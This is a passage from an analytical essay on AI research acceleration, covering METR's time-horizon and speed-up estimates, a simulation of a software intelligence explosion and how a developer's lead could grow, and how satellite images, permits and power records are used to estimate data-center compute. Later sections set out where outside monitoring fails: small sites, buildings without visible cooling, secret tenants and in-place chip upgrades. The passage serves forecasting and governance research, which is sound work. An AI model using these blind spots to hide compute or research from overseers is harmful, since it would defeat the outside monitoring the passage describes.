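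They did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a much lower starting level.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

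Work inside the companies also looks harder than the benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This would put their 50% horizon at OpenAI around two or three hours, far below 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

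Part of this gap is expected, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project, on self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and an experienced employee does the same work faster. But a 33-fold difference still seems too large to ignore, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace a researcher for three days.

OpenAI's agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail three-quarters of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs finished models. That code partly determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips, so the agents are currently weak at one of the jobs that would matter most in a takeoff.

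### Faster coding and faster progress

The companies' own measures of activity have risen steeply. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same post cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

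The simplest such bottleneck is the part of a researcher's job that AI doesn't speed up. If coding takes half of the working day and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of a day, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. Even instant coding would only double productivity if the other half of the work took as long as before.

Anthropic's code output has grown eightfold, and Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer from this how much faster its researchers work. If every piece of code needed its share of thinking, meetings and waiting, and coding used to take half the time, output could have no more than doubled, so the eightfold growth needs another explanation. One possibility in METR's note on the calculation (2026) is that coding became at least 23 times faster but extra code is worth little, because other work holds researchers back. Another is that coding sped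 up less and extra code is very valuable. We can't tell which is right from a count of lines, and some of Kwa's colleagues reject his assumptions.

Time saved also overstates the value of AI when people use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but may improve the research only slightly. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. Such answers are still guesses. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, METR's review (2026) found that the results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

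The best available estimate of overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, staff and compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

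Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of this speed-up. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI multiplied that rate by about 1.6. The effect on a frontier developer's overall progress is real, but much smaller than an eightfold rise in code might suggest.

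*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an early limit, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic kept adding compute over the same period. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

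The public figures had already lagged behind the private ones. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference is small at this speed, but only people with access to the private report could see how close the company was to its own threshold of 2.

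### Why a compute limit would make secrecy harder

If labor can't replace compute, a leader's existing chips will eventually limit its progress, and it will have to buy more to keep accelerating. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt of power, and it uses satellite images and permits to track construction of the largest American sites. A gigawatt site can take up to two years to build, so rivals would have plenty of time to notice it.

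The higher the ceiling, the less protection this gives. If the ceiling were 1.5 times the ordinary pace, a leader that built no new data centers would gain six months in a year, and its existing chips alone could hardly produce a decisive lead. If it were five times the ordinary pace, the leader would gain four years in the same time, well before it had to finish a new data center. Every large developer is building data centers anyway, so a new one wouldn't by itself show whether its owner was ahead or whether its AI researchers had run short of chips.

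## How a lead of months could become a lead of years

A fast takeoff gives a developer a long lead only if it lasts, and only if rivals don't soon start one of their own. The most detailed public estimate of its speed and duration is a simulation that Davidson and Houlden describe in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

The scenario starts when a developer replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labor by 900. From then on, the number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or to understand the results.

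### What goes into the simulation

The most important input is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. A simple economic formula gives a factor of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they share the same chips and duplicate some of each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes another factor of 5.5. In interviews, five human AI researchers' answers implied a factor of 10 when they were asked about the total, and 28 when they were asked about each source of the gain separately. Davidson and Houlden use a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

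They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, the returns to software research, with a median of 1.2. Like Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2, this range rests on the computer vision estimate and large judgment-based adjustments. It also includes a further reduction because returns worsen as software improves.

The most speculative input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, by a common estimate, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated AI researchers might take 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They expect much more room for improvement beyond that, since human brains learn from little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things and are the product of blind evolution. In total they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements.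 Each equals about a year of recent AI progress, because more compute and better software have together produced about a tenfold gain each year. Gains this big would far exceed any on record. The best documented is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

A fourth, less important input is how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At its median value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%.

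### How the simulation runs

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes 11 days. Each later doubling is longer or shorter than the one before by a factor of

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is the fourth input, with a median of 0.3. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, which they choose so that r reaches zero at the limits of software.

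With r at 1.2, the second doubling is only 3% shorter than the first, compared with 11% under the simpler formula without p. By the time software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, r has fallen to 1 and progress starts to slow. A run with every input at its median therefore accelerates only slightly, but it still produces about four years' worth of ordinary AI progress in the first year, nearly all of it from the initial jump in speed.

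Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The results below are in years of overall AI progress, from hardware and software combined, at the recent pace.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

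They advise readers to trust at most the first digit of these numbers, which leaves about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years. The percentages apply only if a developer fully automates its AI research, and they don't indicate when that might happen.

The one-year figures are close to what the initial speed-up alone implies. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute, so software alone has to improve at six times its usual pace to deliver three years of progress in one. In the range they chose for the initial speed-up, 60% of the draws are above 6, and 17% are above the 20 needed for ten years of progress in one. Someone who expects a speed-up of only 3 should therefore put much less than 60% on three years of progress in one, whatever they think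 about feedback loops. The four-month figures depend on acceleration, because three years of progress in four months requires a speed-up of 18, and only 21% of the draws start that high.

The simulation also sets σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute, to 1. A value well below 1 would keep the speed-up near the bottom of the range and rule out the larger leads.

### From a fast pace to a long lead

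Suppose a rival is six months behind and progresses at the ordinary pace, while the leader runs at ten times that pace for four months. The leader makes 40 months' worth of progress and the rival makes four, so the lead grows to 6 + 40 − 4 = 42 months.

In this example, software would have to progress at twenty times its ordinary pace, because software alone is raising the overall pace tenfold. Davidson and Houlden would put the probability of this at a little under 40%, given full automation. A slower takeoff can produce the same lead, but later. In the run with every input at its median, the leader makes about 48 months of progress in a year and the rival makes 12, so the lead again reaches about 42 months.

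Leaks reduce it. In those four months the leader makes 36 months more progress than it would have made at the ordinary pace. If half of that extra progress reaches the rival, the lead grows to 24 months. In general,

lead = starting lead + (pace − 1) × months × (1 − share that leaks)

Even if 90% of the extra progress leaks, the lead grows from 6 months to almost 10. The formula assumes that leaks reach the rival instantly. If half the extra progress leaks but takes three months to arrive, then by the end of month four the rival has received only half of the first month's gains, and the lead is 37.5 months.

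### When the gap peaks and when it closes

A rival that starts six months behind and gets no help continues at the ordinary pace for six months after the leader's takeoff begins, and can then start its own. Suppose both takeoffs run at ten times the ordinary pace and end when software reaches its limits, after ten years' worth of progress (the median in the simulation is 11 years). The table counts progress from the point where a takeoff can start, and leaves out leaks and new chips.

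| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | −6 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 40 | −2 | 42 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 18 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The lead peaks at 60 months when the rival's takeoff begins, stays there until the leader runs out of improvements, and is gone six months after that. In practice the leader would probably slow down well before it ran out, so the gap would start to close earlier and would close more gradually.

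The rival reaches every level of capability only six months after the leader. But during those six months, the leader has systems that would ordinarily take five more years of progress to build. The practical value of its lead depends on what it can do with those systems in that time, and on whether it can stop the rival from following.

The gap peaks at the leader's pace multiplied by the rival's starting lag, unless the limits come first and keep it small. Davidson and Houlden mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software takeoff would bring much more than one tenfold improvement. That is about a year of progress, so if they are right, a six-month lead would grow to no more than about a year and a half.

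### A rival with more or fewer chips

Compute changes this picture because it determines both how many AI researchers a developer can run and how many experiments they can do. In the simulation's formula, at median values, doubling both makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and cutting both to a tenth makes it about four times slower. If the rival's takeoff still begins in month six, this gives:

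| Rival's compute compared with the leader's | Rival's pace in its takeoff | Peak lead in software | When the software gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2.5 times ordinary | 105 months, in month 12 | Month 54 |
| Equal | 10 times | 60 months, in months 6 to 12 | Month 18 |
| Double | 15 times | 60 months, in month 6 | Month 14 |
| Ten times | 40 times | 60 months, in month 6 | Month 8 |

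The rival with a tenth of the compute stays behind for four and a half years, and probably longer, because it would also need better software to train its first automated researchers. Even once its software caught up, it would remain about a year behind in capability for as long as it had a tenth of the chips. A rival with ten times the compute overtakes the leader within two months of starting, so a company could quickly lose a software lead if someone else owns most of the chips.

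The first row roughly matches the position China might be in. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China also has imported and smuggled chips, so its position is better than Huawei's output suggests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and so to a lasting lead. It thinks this lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company is lobbying for those controls and would benefit from them, but its reasoning about experiments is consistent with the formula.

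### Why rivals might keep up

A takeoff magnifies small lags, so one developer might get far ahead even though the leading developers are close together. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores on Artificial Analysis's index in late October: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 for three other models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If several companies automated their research within weeks of each other, each would have little time alone, which may be too little for any of them to get far ahead. But at ten times the ordinary pace, a rival that starts one month late is ten months of ordinary progress behind when its own takeoff begins, and it would have to start within 18 days to keep the gap under six months.

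Ideas also spread as researchers publish papers, change employers and study each other's products, and this has helped followers catch up before. SemiAnalysis finds that in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out, DeepSeek V3 matched it to within about a point and a half on a combined score. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close through large-scale distillation, loopholes in export controls and their own talent.

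People disagree about how much distillation matters. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation, and that Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own advances in model design. This is some evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend on copying, but it isn't decisive, because Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defenses were strengthened.

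Most of these routes would work less well during a hidden takeoff. Nobody can distill a model that its developer doesn't let outsiders use, and a company that wants to protect its lead can stop publishing. What a departing employee knows would go out of date quickly in a fast takeoff. AI systems would also be making most of the discoveries, and they wouldn't leave to work for a rival. A state could still steal the weights or the methods, which would shorten the lead at once. Rivals might also find the same ideas independently, which is harder for the leader to prevent.

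A different argument is that automation will come gradually. If so, one developer may never jump suddenly from the ordinary pace to ten times that pace. The leader might reach twice the ordinary pace when its rivals are at 1.8 times, and then three times when they are at 2.5. Its lead would grow only by the difference, which is 0.2 months per month at first and 0.5 later. Rivals would stay especially close if the leader sold its models.

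But a takeoff that starts gradually can still lead to a large gap. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. They suspect the chance rose because they also used more optimistic values for r and the limits, so the increase isn't evidence that a gradual takeoff is faster. Still, progress can be smooth from month to month and very fast by the end. A gradual takeoff limits the gap mainly by giving rivals time to copy and adapt, which they can do only if they know what the leader is doing.

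### How far apart developers are today

The lags that a takeoff would magnify are now fairly small, at least between models that outsiders can test. The top American companies appear to be within two months of each other. Anthropic had a model that scored 53 on the index by the start of September, OpenAI released one with the same score later that month, and Google followed in October.

Estimates of China's lag vary more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring, although it looked only two months behind on the tests the company chose. In July, CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Import AI (2026) reports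 that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks between the leading open-weight models and the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July upset estimates of a 6-to-12-month lag, which had reassured American policymakers. By Raschka's count, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as effectively closed, with the best American model just 2.7% ahead in March. That figure is hard to compare with the time lags because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

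Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A lag of four to eight months seems reasonable for most Chinese models this year, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may be closer. The lag may become harder to measure because, as Anthropic notes, Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

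At ten times the ordinary pace, a rival with equal compute that starts two months late would fall at most 20 months behind. One that starts four to eight months late would fall 40 to 80 months behind, and further if it had fewer chips. At three times the ordinary pace, the two-month lag would grow to 6 months, and the lag of four to eight months would grow to 12 to 24 months.

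## What satellites, permits and power data show about AI data centers

A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would fall much further behind in a takeoff than one with an equal number, so any estimate of a hidden lead needs a count of chips. Outsiders can estimate the number at the largest sites fairly well, because the chips use enormous amounts of electricity and much of the equipment that powers and cools them stands outdoors. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough power for a city the size of Seattle and covers more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

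### From cleared land to a chip count

Epoch AI keeps a public database of 99 AI data centers, with estimates of their power, compute and cost. According to its *Methodology*, most searches begin with a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of the county until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center in Indiana that they already knew. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites there.

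From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, and researchers tell them apart by three kinds of equipment. Cooling units with fans on top stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often in its own building. If a large building has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters wide, show cleared land and new roofs. To count fans, researchers have to buy images with pixels about 30 centimeters wide.

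Permits provide some of the details that satellite images don't show. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, and the generators' total capacity then gives a second estimate of the site's size. Epoch AI cautions that this method is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, where backup capacity can be far below peak load.

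The researchers then go from cooling to power and from power to chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the power that the servers and network equipment can draw. The researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information. The last two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the AI chips, and together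 come to 1.74 for one of Nvidia's current server racks.

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and each of its chips draws one kilowatt. Dividing 100,000 kilowatts by 1.74 gives about 57,000 chips. Researchers usually convert this count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips with the same combined peak performance. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which is roughly right for Nvidia's B200, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

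The type of chip matters a great deal here, but images don't show it. When nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from separate estimates of which company bought which chips and when, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

### How accurate the cooling estimate is

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, allows an unusually direct check of the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat removal. The listed flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is less than 1% above the model's estimate.

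The Omaha check covers only the first step, from fans to cooling capacity. Estimating the number of chips requires further assumptions that a cooling tower permit doesn't help with. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and the model was nearly perfect for both. For some other sites, it compared the model's results with a different reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers tuned the model on the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that errors of up to a factor of two are possible. Epoch AI generally expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

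Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated one building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error. Using several sources for the same site reduces this risk. Six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

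Misjudging a developer's compute by a factor of 1.4 would change a forecast of its progress fairly little. At the median values in Davidson and Houlden's takeoff simulation, a developer with 1.4 times the compute progresses only about 1.2 times as fast. The initial speed-up from automated research is far more uncertain. For a large site with a known owner, compute is one of the better-measured inputs to the forecast.

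### Two sites where the images and the paperwork disagreed

The Federation of American Scientists used two sites to examine how far researchers can trust companies' own accounts. One is a 100-megawatt data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna also first promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later said that an initial phase would be finished in December 2026.

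The earliest image in the Ajman series, from May 2024, already shows two fenced construction yards. Nobody had yet announced a data center there, and an analyst could not have told from the image that one was coming. A site can therefore be visible for months before anyone can identify it as a data center.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but by April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. Anyone who had estimated the site's own power generation from the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines. The photographs were taken on a commissioned flight, though a good satellite image would also have been enough to count the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

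Colossus also shows how rough the estimates can be. Analysts could infer that a third substation would supply about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the size of a neighboring one with that planned capacity, and the local utility's later figures supported this. But estimates based on cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the site's published capacity was 300 megawatts.

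The study concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than operation. Construction changes a large area of land in a recognizable sequence, from site clearing through foundations, steel and roofing to cooling equipment. An image from the right week may even show where the rows of servers will go. After the building is finished, very little changes outside. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are probably there, but little else.

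### The case against relying on images

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of compute in AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. In the Federation of American Scientists' summary, their reason is that it is hard to tell from the images how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. According to the study, images can still verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

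Heim and Pilz seem to have been too pessimistic about power capacity, at least at the largest sites, but right about the chips. All later chip counts depend on sales data, disclosures or assumptions about what a company would have installed at a given date. This works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases researchers can estimate. It would work much less well for a buyer of smuggled chips or a government that didn't report its purchases, even if the building were clearly visible.

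They are also right about consumption, because a cooling tower indicates how much heat a site can remove, not how much it produces today. Epoch AI finds average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

China is a natural place to try the method because it is the main rival of the United States in AI and is less open about its infrastructure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied it to one of the country's largest AI data centers. The site belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, and has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The north zone's buildings had far fewer cooling towers than the others. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and so need more cooling, so the researchers ruled that zone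 out as a site for them. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power capacity.

Three of the four buildings showed signs of running. In one image, what looks like water vapor hangs above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also lowers its estimate of each building's capacity in use because reports put rack occupancy in the area at about 76%. That leaves about 170 megawatts in operation.

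Cottier and Bye infer that the buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's estimated chip sales and a four-month lag between sale and use. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a roughly fourfold range. The comparison with Colossus 2 is more certain than the estimate itself, because even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's total. The chips explain part of the gap. By Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while the totals in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* imply about 840 for Google's Omaha site. Comparing only the two sites' power would make Horinger's computing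 capacity look much closer to Omaha's than it is.

The Horinger case shows that researchers can estimate the number of chips in a Chinese data center, but not how accurate the estimate is, because they had no confirmed count to compare it with. Their main check was whether Huawei had sold enough chips to fill the buildings, and it had, since Horinger would account for about 11% of all 910C chips. This makes the estimate plausible, but the check isn't independent evidence because the sales figures also went into the estimate.

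By the same calculation, about 800,000 of the 910C chips are somewhere else. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Much of Huawei's output must therefore be at smaller sites, in storage, or at large sites that the search missed.

### What the database misses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) began with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with 44% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Therefore, probably between 21% and 70% of the world's AI compute is at sites that the database doesn't include.

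Much of that compute could be found with more effort. Coverage tripled in thirteen months because the researchers looked at more places, and they are still adding sites. Commercial firms also monitor many sites. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, tracked the weekly progress of 138 American data center projects that made up 82% of the capacity due to open in 2025. Government agencies presumably see more than the researchers or these firms do. But four kinds of compute would be hard to find or attribute even with more effort.

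**Small sites.** Data centers below 100 megawatts attract less attention and may fit into ordinary commercial buildings. Under the assumptions in the example above, a site with 50 megawatts of IT power could have 72,000 H100-equivalents. Sixteen such sites would have about as much compute as Colossus 2. Training one large model across sixteen sites is harder than training it in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But separate copies of an AI researcher don't need to run in the same building, so a takeoff could still make good use of chips spread across many sites.

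**Buildings without visible cooling.** Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't work for these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

**Unknown tenants.** AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret. Even at Google's own site in Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a user only speculatively. This is probably the most serious gap for anyone judging a particular developer's lead, because even a perfect map of the world's data centers would not show how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government has the same problem with China and can't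 know how Chinese companies use compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

**Countries without public permits.** 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that rules differ even within the United States, so some American construction records aren't public. The gaps are much larger abroad. Only three of the 86 sites in the September version of the database were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as China's true share. Chinese records can still help. At Horinger, a local government announcement showed that one building had passed a completion step in September 2026, a few weeks after the latest satellite image.

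### Electricity and heat

Electricity records are sometimes public, and they could show how much power a site actually draws, which images mostly can't. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at Colossus, 142 from a new substation and 8 from an older one, and had asked for another 150. Grid operators also publish some of the large new loads they expect. MISO, for example, reported a list in 2024 that included many data centers.

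A utility's figures leave out any power that a site generates itself, and Colossus had dozens of gas turbines. In other places, the figures may not be available at all. AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits* reports that large international companies in Germany treat data on their data centers as closely held trade secrets. Published figures can also measure different things. The developer of a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts for the IT equipment alone, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility. Comparing one site's IT power with another's total power could therefore be off by more than 40%.

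Heat is another possible sign that a data center is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a Bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, where the largest mine uses about 700 megawatts. The image has a resolution of 3.5 meters and shows where heat escapes and how much. SatVu, the company that took it, launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that such images show when a data center starts running, often days or weeks before any announcement. That claim comes from a company that sells the images, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal monitoring of data centers as a subject for future research.

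Even perfect measurements of a data center's power use and heat would show how hard its chips were working, but not whether they were serving customers or doing AI research.

### How early a site becomes visible

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI sites now go from empty land to first operation in less than two years. The first 13 sites in its database took, or are expected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

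| Site | First public sign | Start of operation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, first AI building | Land clearing, October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| Ajman | Announcement and ground work, October 2024 | December 2026 (planned, first phase) | 26 months |
| DeepSeek's site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Press reports, summer 2026 | Late 2027 or early 2028 (planned, partial) | About 15 to 20 months |
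| Colossus | Start of work in an empty factory, 2024 | 122 days later | 4 months |

DeepSeek's site shows that outsiders may hear of a large Chinese project early even without permit records. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relies on Bloomberg's reporting from people familiar with the plans, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. Outsiders can get even earlier notice of projects in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at all seven of the project's American sites in April. The sites were running 0.6 gigawatts of the more than 9 that the researchers expected by 2029. Over 90% of the capacity was therefore visible before it could train or run any AI models.

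Colossus is the main exception. According to xAI's website, quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company was told the project would take 24 months. It finished in four by moving into a former Electrolux factory. Because xAI didn't have to clear land or put up walls, most of the usual early signs were missing. The cooling units and turbines still had to go outside, but an observer would have had only weeks or a few months to notice them.

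Gaps between images also make it harder to date when a data center started operating. At Horinger, one building wasn't yet running at full capacity on March 5, 2026, and was operating by May 12, so the public record leaves almost ten weeks of uncertainty about when its chips came into use. Analysts can shorten such gaps by ordering more images for hundreds to several thousand dollars each, though clouds can block the view.

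A company can also add compute by replacing old chips with better ones, without a new building. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have about 4.5 times as much compute in 2028 as it has now, but only 1.7 times as much power, so newer chips have to account for much of the growth. If a company put such chips into an existing hall and stayed within the hall's power and cooling limits, satellite images would show the same roof and fans as before.

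## What shows when existing chips are moved from customers to research

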